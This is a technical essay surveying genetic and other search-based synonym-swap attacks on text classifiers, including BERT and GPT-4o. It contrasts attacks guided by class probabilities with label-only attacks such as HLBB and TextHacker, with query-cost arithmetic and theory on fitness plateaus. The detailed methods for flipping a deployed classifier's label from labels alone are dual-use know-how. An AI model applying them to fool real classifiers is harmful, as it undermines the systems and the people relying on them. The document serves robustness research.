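# Genetic attacks on text classifiers that return only a label: the loss of probability guidance and the use of semantic similarity as fitness

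## Synonym-swap attacks and what a classifier reveals to them

A text classifier is a program that assigns each piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Its answer should stay the same when a word is replaced with a synonym, but it often changes. A synonym-swap attack looks for such failures automatically by replacing words with near-synonyms and querying the classifier until the category changes.

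Some of these attacks search with a genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidate texts from the best ones found so far. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) ranks texts higher when the classifier gives a higher probability to a wrong category. For classifiers that return only the category, *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) ranks texts higher when they are closer in meaning to the original. Later papers call this 2020 attack HLBB or HLA.

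Researchers run these attacks to measure and then improve a classifier's robustness, meaning how well its correct answers survive harmless rewording. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) state this aim in *TextAttack*, which presents a software library of 16 published attacks. When they trained a small sentiment classifier on the output of one attack, its accuracy under that attack rose from 2% to 30%, but its accuracy on ordinary text fell from 77% to 62%.

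### From probabilities to a label

For a text x, a classifier computes a probability p_c(x) for every class c. The probabilities add up to 1, and the prediction f(x) is the class with the highest probability. Morris and colleagues give an example from a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model from Google. For "Perfect performance by the actor", the classifier computes 99% for positive and 1% for negative, so it predicts positive. When "Spotless" replaces "Perfect", it predicts negative, with a probability that rounds to 100%.

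The "Spotless" sentence is an adversarial text: a version of a correctly classified text, altered so that the classifier errs although the meaning should be unchanged. The classifier under test is the victim classifier, and a change of its predicted label away from the correct one is a flip. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *TextHacker*, write the definition as

f(x′) ≠ f(x) = y, with d(x′, x) < ε,

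where x′ is the altered text, y the correct label, d a distance between the two texts and ε the largest distance allowed. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, set a minimum similarity instead of a maximum distance. In both versions a number that a program can compute stands in for sameness of meaning, and an attack can satisfy the number while the meaning changes.

Replacing one word with a synonym is sometimes enough to change a classifier's prediction. In an example from Maheshwary and colleagues, BERT's prediction goes from positive to negative when "Highly watchable stuff" becomes "Exceedingly watchable stuff". Alzantot and colleagues attack a classifier that predicts whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Changing "runner" to "racer" moved its prediction from entailment at 86% to contradiction at 43%, which can be the highest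 probability when there are three classes. A tester who saw only the label "contradiction" could not tell this 43% prediction from a near-certain one.

### Levels of access

What a tester can learn from a query therefore depends on how much of the computation the classifier's owner exposes.

| Access | Other names | What the tester gets for "Perfect performance by the actor" |
|---|---|---|
| Internals | White-box | Architecture, parameters and gradients, along with the probabilities |
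| Score access | Soft-label, score-based | Positive 99%, negative 1% |
| Label-only access | Hard-label, decision-based | Positive |

Gradients are the rates at which the output would change if the numbers representing each word changed slightly, so a tester who has them can see which words matter. A tester with only score access has to probe the classifier, as Jin and colleagues do by deleting each word in turn and recording how far the probability of the correct class falls. A fall from 99% to, say, 80% marks an influential word even though the label has not changed. With label-only access, the classifier returns "positive" both before and after the same deletion. Yu and colleagues suspect that an earlier attempt to learn word importance from labels did poorly because most changes to a correctly classified text don't change its label.

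Access to a classifier's scores and access to only its labels both count as black-box, since the classifier's internals stay hidden. Some testers work without scores by training a substitute classifier and hoping that texts that fool it also fool the victim, but this takes suitable training data and a lot of computing. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) justify using only labels by saying that most commercial interfaces return no confidence scores, though they cite no survey of such interfaces.

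### Synonym sets

An attack can replace each word in the text only with a word from its synonym set, which usually consists of the word's nearest neighbours among word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers learned from the contexts in which a word occurs, so words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. Antonyms also occur in similar contexts, so they can be near neighbours too. In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) found that the nearest neighbour of "east" in GloVe, a widely used collection of vectors, was "west". The five nearest to "expensive" included "cheaper" and "inexpensive".

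Their remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts the trained vectors to minimise the sum of three penalties. Let d = 1 − cos(u, w) be the distance between the vectors u and w of two words. Each pair of known antonyms adds max(0, 1 − d), which is zero when the angle between the vectors is at least 90°. Each pair of known synonyms adds d, which is zero only when the vectors point the same way. The third penalty applies when words that started as close neighbours move further apart, and it keeps the rest of the vocabulary roughly in place. Mrkšić and colleagues took 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs from existing lexical databases.

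After the adjustment, the neighbours of "east" were "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly", and the neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". This is better than before, but words such as "afford" are not synonyms. On a standard test of word similarity, the correlation between GloVe's ranking and the human ranking rose from 0.41 to 0.58. For a stronger collection of vectors, it rose from 0.69 to 0.74, compared with 0.78 for the average human annotator.

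Attacks then trim the neighbours in different ways. Jin and colleagues keep at most 50, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7 to the original word, and drop any with a different part of speech, which would remove "afford". Maheshwary and colleagues also start from 50 and check the part of speech. Yu and colleagues allow only four.

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) point out in *Searching for a Search Method* that a text with W words, each with T possible replacements, has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions. For a 20-word sentence, that is about 95 trillion texts with only four synonyms per word, and about 10^34 with fifty. An attack can't try them all, so it needs a rule for deciding which texts to try next.

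### The similarity score

Twenty acceptable swaps can still add up to an unacceptable sentence, so most studies also compare the two texts as wholes. For this they use a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a single vector. The usual choice is the one that Cer, Yang and colleagues introduced in *Universal Sentence Encoder* (2018), which outputs 512 numbers for an English text of any length. The similarity score is the cosine between the vector u of the original and the vector v of the altered text:

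cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Identical texts score 1, and the score falls as the vectors turn away from each other.

Cer and colleagues checked their encoder against human ratings of sentence pairs and found a correlation of 0.78 for the larger version and 0.72 for the faster one. They converted the cosine into an angle because angles did better on average than the raw cosines that attack papers generally use.

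Jin and colleagues report two findings that limit what can be learned from the similarity score. The encoder is less sensitive to changes of meaning in sentences of under about 20 words, so scores on short and long texts are not directly comparable. They also found, using a linear fit, that the share of words swapped accounted for 94% of the variation in similarity on classification tasks. In such results, the score adds little to a count of swaps. It can still separate a good swap from a bad one within a single text, which is how a search uses it.

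### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and improves it over many rounds, or generations. In a synonym-swap attack, each candidate is a complete altered text. A fitness function scores each candidate, and the scores determine which candidates survive and breed.

Suppose the population contains "Spotless performance by the actor" and "Perfect showing by the actor". Selection draws two parents at random, favoring candidates with higher fitness. Crossover builds a child by taking the word at each position from one parent or the other, so this pair could produce "Spotless showing by the actor" or, just as easily, the original sentence. Mutation then replaces a word in the child with one that neither parent had, perhaps changing "actor" to "performer". The algorithm repeats these steps until it has a new generation. It usually carries the best candidate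 over unchanged so that the best fitness cannot get worse.

Alzantot and colleagues chose this method because it needs no gradients. Words are discrete, so no small step leads from "perfect" to "spotless" as one does between neighboring shades of grey in an image. Crossover and mutation can operate on discrete words, and they work the same way whatever goal the fitness function sets. If computing the fitness requires the victim's answer, each evaluation also requires a query.

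### How studies count success

The success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds an adversarial text that meets the study's limits. Some papers instead report after-attack accuracy, the share of all texts that the victim still classifies correctly after the attack. Jin and colleagues, for instance, lowered BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. Dividing the loss of 74.5 points by the original 86.0 gives a success rate of about 87%.

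The perturbation rate, which is the number of changed words divided by the length of the text, averaged 16.7% in this experiment. The attack also made an average of 166 queries per text. A query budget limits how many times the attack may query the victim for a prediction on one text.

A success rate means little without such limits, because it can rise while the attack and the victim stay the same. Guo and colleagues ran Jin's attack against BERT, again on short film reviews, and it succeeded on 13.7% of texts with a limit of 50 queries, 51.9% with 100 and 73.2% with 150. Yoo and colleagues kept the 2018 genetic algorithm and the victim fixed but varied the permitted swaps and their accompanying filters. The success rate was 37.6% with counter-fitted neighbours, 62.1% with synonyms from the lexical database WordNet and 89.3% with replacements from HowNet, a database that breaks words down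 into units of meaning.

Limits on the quality of the altered text can affect an attack's success even more. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two synonym-swap attacks and found that 38% of the altered texts contained new grammatical errors. Tightening the limits to better preserve meaning and grammar lowered the success rate by more than 70 percentage points.

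Studies do not agree on what counts as a successful attack. Yu and colleagues count a success only if the perturbation rate is below 25%, and they allow 2,000 queries per text for classification. Maheshwary and colleagues discard texts above 25%. Guo and colleagues evidently have no such limit, since HLBB changed 39% of the words on average in their experiments with 100 queries per news item. Their success rates therefore measure something different from Yu's.

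### Test sets and victims

Most of the experiments use the same few public test sets. The lengths and accuracies here come from Maheshwary and colleagues.

| Test set | Task | Classes | Average length in words | BERT's accuracy before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 3 | 8 | 89.1% |
| MR | Sentiment of single sentences from film reviews | 2 | 20 | 86.0% |
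| AG News | Topic of a news item | 4 | 43 | 94.2% |
| Yahoo | Topic of a question and its top answer | 10 | 150 | 79.1% |
| Yelp | Sentiment of customer reviews | 2 | 152 | 96.5% |
| IMDB | Sentiment of full film reviews | 2 | 215 | 90.0% |

Text length matters a good deal because a 25% limit on changed words allows at most two swaps in an eight-word sentence but 53 in a 215-word review. Alzantot and colleagues attribute their lower success on SNLI to its short sentences.

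Three victim models also recur in these studies. WordCNN is a convolutional network that detects patterns in windows of three, four or five words. WordLSTM is a recurrent network that processes the text word by word in both directions. BERT, in the version used here, has 12 layers and 110 million parameters and is trained on large amounts of general text before it is trained on the task. On MR, it is the most accurate of the three and the hardest to fool. The attack by Jin and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 11.5%, compared with 2.8% for WordCNN and 3.1% for WordLSTM.

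All three are very small compared with current language models. Guo and colleagues still used them in 2026 but added LLaMA 2, Vicuna and GPT-4o. With 50 queries per text and access only to labels, the attacks they compared flipped 90.7% of BERT's correct answers on MR and 71.7% of GPT-4o's.

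## The genetic attack that follows class probabilities

The 2018 attack by Alzantot and colleagues requires score access and a target label t, which is the wrong label that the victim is meant to return. For a film review that the victim correctly classifies as negative, t is "positive". On SNLI, t is "contradiction" when the original label is "entailment", and the reverse. The fitness of a candidate text x′ is p_t(x′), the victim's probability for the target label.

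### The Perturb routine

A routine named Perturb makes all the word swaps. It takes a text, either the original or one that the search has already altered, and changes one word in four steps:

1. It picks a word at random, skipping common articles and prepositions. A word's chance of being picked is proportional to its number of neighbours within a distance of 0.5 in the counter-fitted word vectors.
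2. It finds the word's 8 nearest neighbours and drops any that are more than 0.5 away.
3. It uses a language model to score how well each remaining neighbour fits the surrounding words, and keeps the best 4.
4. It tries each of the 4 in the text, queries the victim each time, and returns the version with the highest p_t.

Suppose the victim gives "Perfect performance by the actor" a 1% probability of being negative, and replacing "performance" with each of four candidates gives probabilities of 1%, 2%, 1% and 3%. Perturb inserts the fourth candidate. The victim labels all four versions positive, so the choice depends entirely on the probabilities.

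These steps don't cover the case where all four candidates lower p_t, and two implementations of the attack handle it differently. OpenAttack, a library of text attacks, leaves the text unchanged if no candidate improves the score. TextAttack tries another word.

### From one generation to the next

The search starts with 60 texts, each made by one call to Perturb on the original. It then runs for at most 20 generations.

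In each generation, the algorithm gets the fitness F_i of every text and finds the highest. If the victim already predicts t for that text, the search stops and returns it. Otherwise the text passes unchanged into the next generation, and the algorithm breeds 59 children to fill the other places. It draws two parents for each child, choosing text i with probability

P(i) = F_i / (F_1 + F_2 + … + F_60).

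Crossover favours neither parent, and Perturb then changes one word of the child.

Since the formula depends on ratios, even very small probabilities can guide the search. A text with a 3% probability of being negative is three times as likely to become a parent as one with 1%, even though the victim assigns both a very high probability of being positive.

If each parent has one swap, at different positions, the child inherits both swaps a quarter of the time, one of them half the time, and neither a quarter of the time. Losing a swap can be useful because some swaps stop helping once others are in place. Applying Perturb repeatedly to a single text rarely restores an original word.

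Because the search stops as soon as the label changes, the altered texts tend to lie just past the decision boundary. Alzantot and colleagues print four altered reviews, and the victim model gives the wrong label a probability between 51% and 63% in each. In one, "terrible" became "horrific" twice and "horrifying" once, two other words changed, and the prediction went from 78% negative to 60% positive.

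The victim model also gave the correct labels of the four original reviews fairly low probabilities, between 51% and 78%. But the attack also works on texts that a model classifies confidently. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) ran a modified version against a normally trained convolutional network. In 92% of the successful attacks, the network had given the correct label a probability above 70% on the original text.

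### Where the probability enters

| Step | What the algorithm compares | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a synonym | p_t for up to 4 versions of a text | Scores |
| Accepting the swap (in the two libraries) | The score before and after the swap | Scores |
| Choosing parents | p_t for all 60 texts | Scores |
| Choosing the survivor | The highest p_t among the 60 | Scores |
| Stopping | Whether the predicted label is t | Label only |

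The other decisions, such as which word to change and which neighbours fit the context, don't involve the victim. If the victim returned only labels, the first four steps would have nothing to compare until some text had already changed the label. OpenAttack lists class probabilities as a requirement for the attack. Its code also ends the attack when every fitness value is zero, because the formula for choosing parents would then divide by zero.

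### What a run costs

Each call to Perturb makes up to 4 queries, so building the first 60 texts takes up to 240. Measuring their fitness takes another 60. Each later generation needs only 59 calls to Perturb because the best text carries over, which makes up to 236 queries plus 60 for fitness. A search that never succeeds therefore costs up to

240 + 20 × (60 + 236) = 6,160 queries.

A program can skip the separate fitness queries by storing the victim's answers from Perturb, which reduces the maximum to 4,960 queries. This is close to the estimate from Yoo and colleagues, on the order of g × p × T queries for g generations, p texts and T replacements per word, which is 20 × 60 × 4 = 4,800 here. TextAttack stores the answers but also queries each child before perturbing it, which cancels most of the reduction.

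These formulas do not include text length, but longer texts usually need more swaps, which take time to accumulate. A child can have at most all of both parents' swaps plus one new one, so the maximum number of swaps grows from 1 to 3, 7 and 15 over three rounds of breeding. Changing 15 words of a 100-word review therefore takes at least three rounds, or about 1,200 queries if every word has four candidates.

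Alzantot and colleagues report running times instead of query counts. On one graphics card, successful attacks took an average of 43.5 seconds on a review and 5 seconds on an SNLI pair. Yoo and colleagues counted queries when they ran the genetic search against BERT with strict filters on the replacements. Successful attacks averaged 78 queries on SNLI, 516 on MR and 5,098 on Yelp. One of the limits that Guo and colleagues used, 150 queries, would end the search before it had finished building the first 60 texts if every word had four candidates.

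### The 2018 experiments

Alzantot and colleagues tested the attack on two small classifiers. The IMDB review classifier was a recurrent network (an LSTM) with 128 units. The SNLI classifier added up the word vectors of each sentence and passed the two sums through three more layers. The reviews averaged 229 words, but the experiments limited them to 100. In SNLI, the attack could change only the second sentence of each pair, which averaged nine words.

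| | IMDB | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified texts attacked | 1,000 | 500 |
| Victim's accuracy before the attack | 90% | 83% |
| Limit on words changed | 20% | 25% |
| Genetic attack: success rate | 97% | 70% |
| Genetic attack: average share of words changed | 14.7% | 23% |
| Greedy baseline: success rate | 52% | Not run |
| Greedy baseline: average share of words changed | 19% | Not run |

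On SNLI, the successful attacks averaged nearly two changes, the most the limit allows. Alzantot and colleagues did not run the baseline there because it could not succeed within that limit.

The attack's success rate depends heavily on the setup. In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) ran the same attack with its recommended settings on other victim models. It succeeded on 86.9% of IMDB reviews and 44.4% of SNLI pairs against a bidirectional LSTM, and on 87.5% and 44.3% against BERT. They used only texts of 10 to 100 words and allowed changes to 25% of the words, so a tighter limit on changes cannot explain the lower figures.

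Alzantot and colleagues also tried to improve the sentiment model by retraining it from scratch with 1,000 of the attack's altered reviews added to the training data. The model learned to classify those reviews almost perfectly, but it was no more robust to new attacks on the test set.

### How much the population adds

The greedy baseline in the 2018 experiments applies Perturb repeatedly to a single text. It uses probabilities to choose synonyms but has no parents, crossover or competing candidates. The genetic attack had a success rate 45 percentage points higher and changed fewer words. Alzantot and colleagues attribute this advantage to the population.

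However, the two searches also differ in how many texts they try. In a 100-word review, a single sequence of 20 swaps takes about 80 queries, compared with up to 6,160 for the genetic search. A fairer control would have run 60 separate sequences without crossover, for the same number of queries. The baseline also changed 19% of words on average, close to the 20% limit, which suggests that many of its attempts failed because they ran out of allowed changes.

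Yoo and colleagues compared search methods using the same victim models and the same permitted swaps. One method visits the words in random order and picks the highest-scoring synonym for each, much as the 2018 baseline does. Another, called greedy search, tries every permitted swap at every position, keeps the best one and repeats. The results below are for BERT with counter-fitted neighbours and no limit on queries.

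| Search | Yelp: success rate | Yelp: average queries | MR: success rate | MR: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word order | 29.9% | 61 | 17.6% | 12 |
| Greedy search | 39.5% | 810 | 20.6% | 35 |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% | 5,098 | 21.8% | 516 |

The genetic algorithm's lead over random word order is 8 points on Yelp and 4 on MR, far less than the 45-point lead in 2018. Part of the reason may be that Yoo and colleagues set no limit on the share of words changed. A strict limit favors a search that needs fewer changes, and on Yelp reviews that every method could flip, the genetic algorithm changed 5.1% of the words while random order changed 8.2%.

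Greedy search did about as well as the genetic algorithm and used far fewer queries. Beam search, which extends the eight best texts at each step instead of one, did better than both. The genetic algorithm used more queries than beam search in 11 of 15 combinations of victim, test set and permitted swaps, but had a higher success rate in only one of them.

These results suggest that most of the 2018 attack's strength comes from the class probabilities. With them to guide the search, improving one text step by step works nearly as well as breeding a population of 60 texts.

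### Drift, and what a failed attack proves

Perturb looks up neighbours of the words in the current text, even if earlier swaps have changed them. A word can therefore change several times, each time to a near neighbour, and end up far from the original word. When Jia and colleagues took a vocabulary of 50,000 words and grouped all words connected by a chain of neighbours, one group contained 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

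The language model is a weak safeguard against this because it uses only one word of context on either side of the swap. Jia and colleagues used a faster model with six words of context on either side, took all neighbours from the original text and allowed each word to change only once. TextAttack's version also forbids repeated changes, and it accepts any wrong label instead of requiring a chosen one. Results reported for "the genetic attack" may therefore come from somewhat different algorithms.

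Jia and colleagues also measured how much their version of the attack could miss. They calculated a range guaranteed to contain the classifier's output for every permitted combination of swaps. If the whole range gives the correct label, no permitted combination can change that label. A convolutional network trained to keep these ranges narrow classified 75.0% of IMDB reviews correctly under the genetic attack, and the ranges guaranteed correct labels for 74.2%. At most 0.8% of the reviews were therefore vulnerable but missed by the attack.

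For a similar network trained on extra reviews with random synonym swaps, accuracy under attack was 35.2%, but the method could guarantee only 0.3%. The network's true robustness could be anywhere between the two. When a genetic attack fails, the text may be safe, or the search may have missed a way to change its label. For 1,000 reviews and the first network, the method took 5 seconds, while the attack took more than three hours.

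### Other evolutionary searches that use scores

Zang and colleagues replaced the genetic algorithm with particle swarm optimisation, a method inspired by flocks of birds. Each of 60 "particles" is a complete text, which starts as the original with one random swap. The search records the best text that each particle has reached and the best that any particle has reached, both judged by the target label's probability. Particles then move towards these two texts by copying words from them. For each word, a number v, the velocity, sets the chance of copying to 1/(1 + e^(−v)), and the search updates it by

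v ← ωv + (1 − ω)(I₁ + I₂).

I₁ is 1 if the word matches the particle's own best text and −1 if it doesn't, and I₂ is defined the same way for the best text overall. The weight ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during the search, so earlier velocities matter less and less. If a word keeps differing from both texts, v approaches −2, which gives a 12% chance of copying in any one move. Early moves favour the particle's own best text, and later moves favour the best text overall. Random swaps continue, but they become less likely as the share of changed words grows, and they stop once half the words have changed.

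With synonyms from WordNet and the same population size and number of rounds, the swarm succeeded against BERT on 96.2% of IMDB reviews and 62.6% of SNLI pairs, compared with 92.9% and 56.0% for the genetic algorithm. However, the two methods can use different numbers of queries in the same number of rounds. When Yoo and colleagues tested both on Yelp with counter-fitted neighbours, the swarm averaged 20,279 queries per success, about four times as many as the genetic algorithm.

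Recent attacks still rely on scores. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) assumes that each query returns a prediction with a probability. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) uses class scores to choose both replacement words and parents. Its genetic attack cut BERT's accuracy on MR from 84.2% to 19.5%, with an average of 133 queries and 20.7% of words changed. The attack places no limit on similarity or part of speech, and in one news headline it replaced "Congress" with "Senate".

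Genetic attacks on image classifiers use scores too. Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, define fitness as

log p_t − log(sum of the probabilities of all other classes),

so a candidate scores higher when the target gains probability and the other classes lose it. Selection works much as in the text attack, but mutation adds small random changes to pixel values without querying the victim, so each new image costs only one query. With a population of just six, the attack needed a median of 804 queries on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. An earlier attack that estimated gradients from the scores needed about 2.06 million. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, GenAttack's median was 11,081 queries. Alzantot and colleagues put the cost of a different attack, one that used only the predicted label, at about 72 times as many.

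## What selection can do when every query returns only a label

The simplest way to run the 2018 genetic attack on a classifier that returns only labels is to give a text a fitness of 1 if it flips the label and 0 otherwise. With a small fix the algorithm still runs, but all its candidates have the same fitness until one flips the label.

Suppose that a short review has 20 replaceable words with four synonyms each. The victim classifier labels the original "positive" and switches to "negative" only when four particular words are each replaced by one particular synonym. The other 16 words make no difference. Of the 95 trillion possible versions of this review, one in 625 (about 153 billion) flips the label, and each of these has at least four swaps.

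### A fitness of 0 or 1 in the 2018 algorithm

When Perturb, the swap routine of Alzantot and colleagues, tries a word's four synonyms in the original review, all four score 0 and the routine has to break a tie. Breaking it at random makes the swap random. If the routine instead takes the first tied candidate, as standard routines for finding a maximum do, a word gets the same synonym nearly every time and the search can't reach most combinations.

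The acceptance rules in the two software libraries make this worse. OpenAttack accepts only swaps that improve the score, and only a swap that flips the label improves on 0. Without a flip, all 60 texts in its first generation would be copies of the original, and the attack would have tested only single swaps. When no swap improves the score, TextAttack moves on to another word, where the swaps would also score 0.

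Suppose instead that the program breaks ties at random and accepts every swap. The survivor is then a random pick from 60 texts that all score 0, and the formula for choosing parents gives 0/0. A programmer can avoid the error by giving every text the same chance, 1/60, but then fitness has no influence on which texts become parents.

Crossover and mutation still run, so swaps accumulate. A child inherits, on average, the mean of its parents' swap counts, and Perturb usually adds one more. In the 20-word review, the average rises from 1 changed word to about 13 over 19 rounds of breeding. By the fourth round it exceeds four words, the 20% limit that Alzantot and colleagues set for film reviews.

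The search ends at the first text with a fitness of 1, so no such text ever becomes a parent. The algorithm is therefore reduced to random substitution with a stopping rule, and each swap takes four queries.

### Flat landscapes in theory

Researchers who study evolutionary algorithms call a region of equal fitness a plateau, and they have calculated how long a search takes to leave one. They often compare two problems in which the algorithm must find a hidden string of n zeros and ones. In OneMax, the fitness of a guess is the number of positions where it matches the hidden string. In Needle, the fitness is 1 for the hidden string and 0 for every other string.

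Flipping one bit at a time and keeping the better string solves OneMax in at most n + 1 queries, or 21 for a string of 20 bits. Wang, Zheng and Doerr (2021) report in *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* that most classic evolutionary algorithms need more, on the order of n log n or worse. For Needle, they cite a proof that no method, genetic algorithms included, can average fewer than 2^(n−1) + 0.5 queries, or about 524,000 for 20 bits. Carola Doerr (2018) explains in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* that queries reveal nothing about the hidden string until one matches it, so the best strategy is to guess at random without repeats.

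Evolution does worse than that. The simplest evolutionary algorithm keeps one string, flips each bit with a small probability p and accepts the result unless its fitness is lower. Doerr and Kelley (2023), in *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis*, proved that on Needle it takes an average of exactly

Σ C(n, j) / (1 − (1 − 2p)^j), summed over j from 1 to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j positions out of n. With the usual p = 1/n, this is about 1.6 × 2^n, or 1.7 million steps for 20 bits. The algorithm takes about three times as long as guessing without repeats because it keeps returning to strings it has already tried. Doerr and Kelley note that optimising Needle is equivalent to optimising without any selection.

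Attacking the review is an easier problem because many of its altered versions flip the label. *The Runtime of Random Local Search on the Generalized Needle Problem* (Doerr and Kelley, 2024) studies a Needle with many solutions, where every string within k bits of the target counts as a success. The algorithm flips one random bit per step and accepts every change until it hits a solution, so it takes an unbiased random walk. When k is small compared with the string length n, the average time is close to 2^n / C(n, k), roughly the number of strings divided by the number of solutions. The search time therefore falls in proportion to the number of solutions, even though the walk is still unguided.

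The Royal Road functions lie between these extremes. They divide the string into blocks of d bits and add to the score only when every bit in a block is right. The 2023 paper by Doerr and Kelley cites a time on the order of 2^d × (n/d) × log(n/d + 1) for the same simple algorithm, so the time grows exponentially with the block size but not with the length of the string. Similarly, the difficulty of attacking the review comes from the number of words that must change together, and adding irrelevant words barely matters if the attack is allowed to replace them all.

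### Working outwards from the original

Suppose the classifier returned class probabilities, and each of the four key swaps visibly raised the probability of "negative" while other swaps added nothing. Suppose also that the label flipped once all four were in place. A tester could then try each of the 20 × 4 = 80 single swaps, note the four that raise the probability, and combine them. The assumption is generous, since in real classifiers the effect of one swap can depend on the others, but step-by-step searches exploit this kind of structure.

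When the classifier returns only a label, the same 80 queries all return "positive". So do all 3,040 pairs of swaps and all 72,960 triples. Among the 1,240,320 ways to swap four words, exactly one flips the label. A tester who tries the smallest edits first would make 76,080 queries without seeing any change, then need an average of about 620,000 more to find the one that works.

Larger edits are more likely to work, because they are more likely to include the right four.

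| Words replaced at random | Chance that the label flips |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | None |
| 4 | 1 in 1,240,320 |
| 6 | 1 in 82,688 |
| 10 | 1 in 5,906 |
| 15 | 1 in 909 |
| 20 | 1 in 256 |

When all 20 words change, each of the four key words has a one in four chance of getting the right synonym, so the chance that all four do is (1/4)^4, or 1 in 256. A tester who repeats the full replacement with fresh synonyms therefore needs 256 queries on average. The chance of a flip is 44% within 150 queries and above 99.9% within 2,000. The initialisation in TextHacker, the attack by Yu and colleagues, works much like this, but each word's candidates include the original word, which lowers the chance to 1 in 625.

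HLBB, the attack by Maheshwary and colleagues, sets a stricter limit on changes. It swaps words at random until the label flips or 30% of the words have changed. In the invented review the limit is six words, and with four synonyms per word, one such attempt would almost certainly fail. But HLBB succeeds on more than 90% of texts in most of their experiments, so real classifiers must flip far more readily than the invented one. Several different sets of swaps can flip a real label, and several synonyms of the same word may work equally well.

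Random replacement would become impractical in harder versions of this example. If eight words had to change together, the chance of success would fall from 1 in 256 to 1 in 65,536. If each word had 50 synonyms and only one worked, the chance would be 1 in 6.25 million even with four key words.

### Working back from a flipped text

Suppose a full replacement has flipped the label. The text is a poor adversarial example because every replaceable word has changed, but it is a useful starting point. When the tester restores one original word, the label returns to "positive" if that word is one of the four that matter and stays "negative" if it is one of the other 16. Restoring each of the 20 words therefore identifies all four. The whole procedure takes an average of 276 queries and ends at the same four-word change as the search that starts from small edits, which takes nearly 700,000.

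Before the flip, an answer of "positive" means that at least one key swap is missing, but not which one. After the flip, all the key swaps are present, so if reverting one word changes the label, that word must be responsible. Caulfield and Seshia (2019) proved a general version of this in *Modularity in Query-Based Concept Learning*. In their setting, a learner tries to work out a rule made of k independent parts and can ask only whether an item satisfies all of them. If each part would take q queries to learn separately, the whole rule can take q^k queries. Once the learner has one item that satisfies the rule, k²q queries are always enough. At four queries per part, having such an item reduces the figure from 256 to 64 for a rule with four parts, and from 65,536 to 256 for a rule with eight.

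The reversions are a textbook procedure in learning theory. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) describes it for rules that require certain bits to be 1. The learner starts with every bit set to 1, which always satisfies the rule, and turns the bits off one at a time to see which ones the rule requires.

In a long text, reverting words in groups takes fewer queries than reverting them one at a time. If at most r of the n words matter, a tester can divide the changed words into 2r groups and revert one group at a time. At least half of the groups contain no key word, so each round removes about half of the unnecessary changes. *On Exact Learning Monotone DNF from Membership Queries* (2014) gives a total of about 2r log₂(n/2r) + 2r queries. With four key words, this is about 19 queries instead of 20 for a 20-word text, and about 45 instead of 200 for a 200-word text.

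These guarantees assume that restoring an original word never helps to flip the label. The invented classifier satisfies this assumption, but real ones may not. In a real classifier, restoring one word can bring back the correct label, and restoring a second word as well can flip it again. Testing words one at a time can then stop at a text with more changes than necessary, while a search that tries combinations may find one with fewer.

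Real texts seem to share the basic asymmetry. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work in which synonym swaps easily returned adversarial texts to their correct labels, and they base TextHacker on this finding. TextHacker learns which words matter by changing a text that the victim already misclassifies. HLBB exploits the same asymmetry by starting its genetic search from a misclassified text, with semantic similarity as the fitness.

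Semantic similarity would not help until the search has found a text that changes the label. Fitness based on similarity would favor texts close to the original, which are the least likely to get a different label, and the original itself would have the highest fitness.

### How much one answer reveals

The difference between the two starting points can be put in bits. If an answer has two possible values, and one of them occurs with probability p, the answer carries an average of

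H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This reaches its maximum of 1 when both values are equally likely, and it is 0 when the tester already knows the answer. The table assumes a tester who knows that four words matter but doesn't know which four, or which synonyms they need.

| Query on the 20-word review | Chance of the rarer answer | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One swap in the original, label only | 0 | 0 |
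| Four random swaps in the original, label only | 1 in 1,240,320 | 0.00002 |
| Random replacement of all 20 words, label only | 1 in 256 | 0.04 |
| One swap in the original, with the additive score | 1 in 20 | 0.29 |
| First reversion from the fully replaced text, label only | 1 in 5 | 0.72 |

Later reversions give somewhat different amounts of information, because the tester knows there are only four key words and can count how many are left to find.

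Identifying the right four-word edit takes log₂(1,240,320), or about 20, bits. Doerr explains that a query with k possible answers reveals at most log₂ k bits, so a two-class label reveals at most one. In principle, labels could identify the edit in little more than 20 queries, but almost every answer near the original text is predictable and so reveals little. A label from a reversion gives more than twice as much information as the score for a single swap, which suggests that the choice of text to query can matter more than whether the victim returns a label or a score.

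The link between the information in each reply and the number of queries needed also appears outside text classifiers. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, found that when attacks on large language models adapted to the replies, the number of queries they needed was inversely proportional to the information in each reply.

### Does the 2018 attack fail on labels?

Maheshwary and colleagues write that guidance by the target label's probability "will fail due to unavailability of probability scores". This is literally true, because an algorithm can't compare numbers it doesn't have. But they compare HLBB with the results that the 2018 attack achieved with scores, and did not run that attack with labels in place of probabilities. They conclude more mildly that most earlier attacks "will not work as well" without scores.

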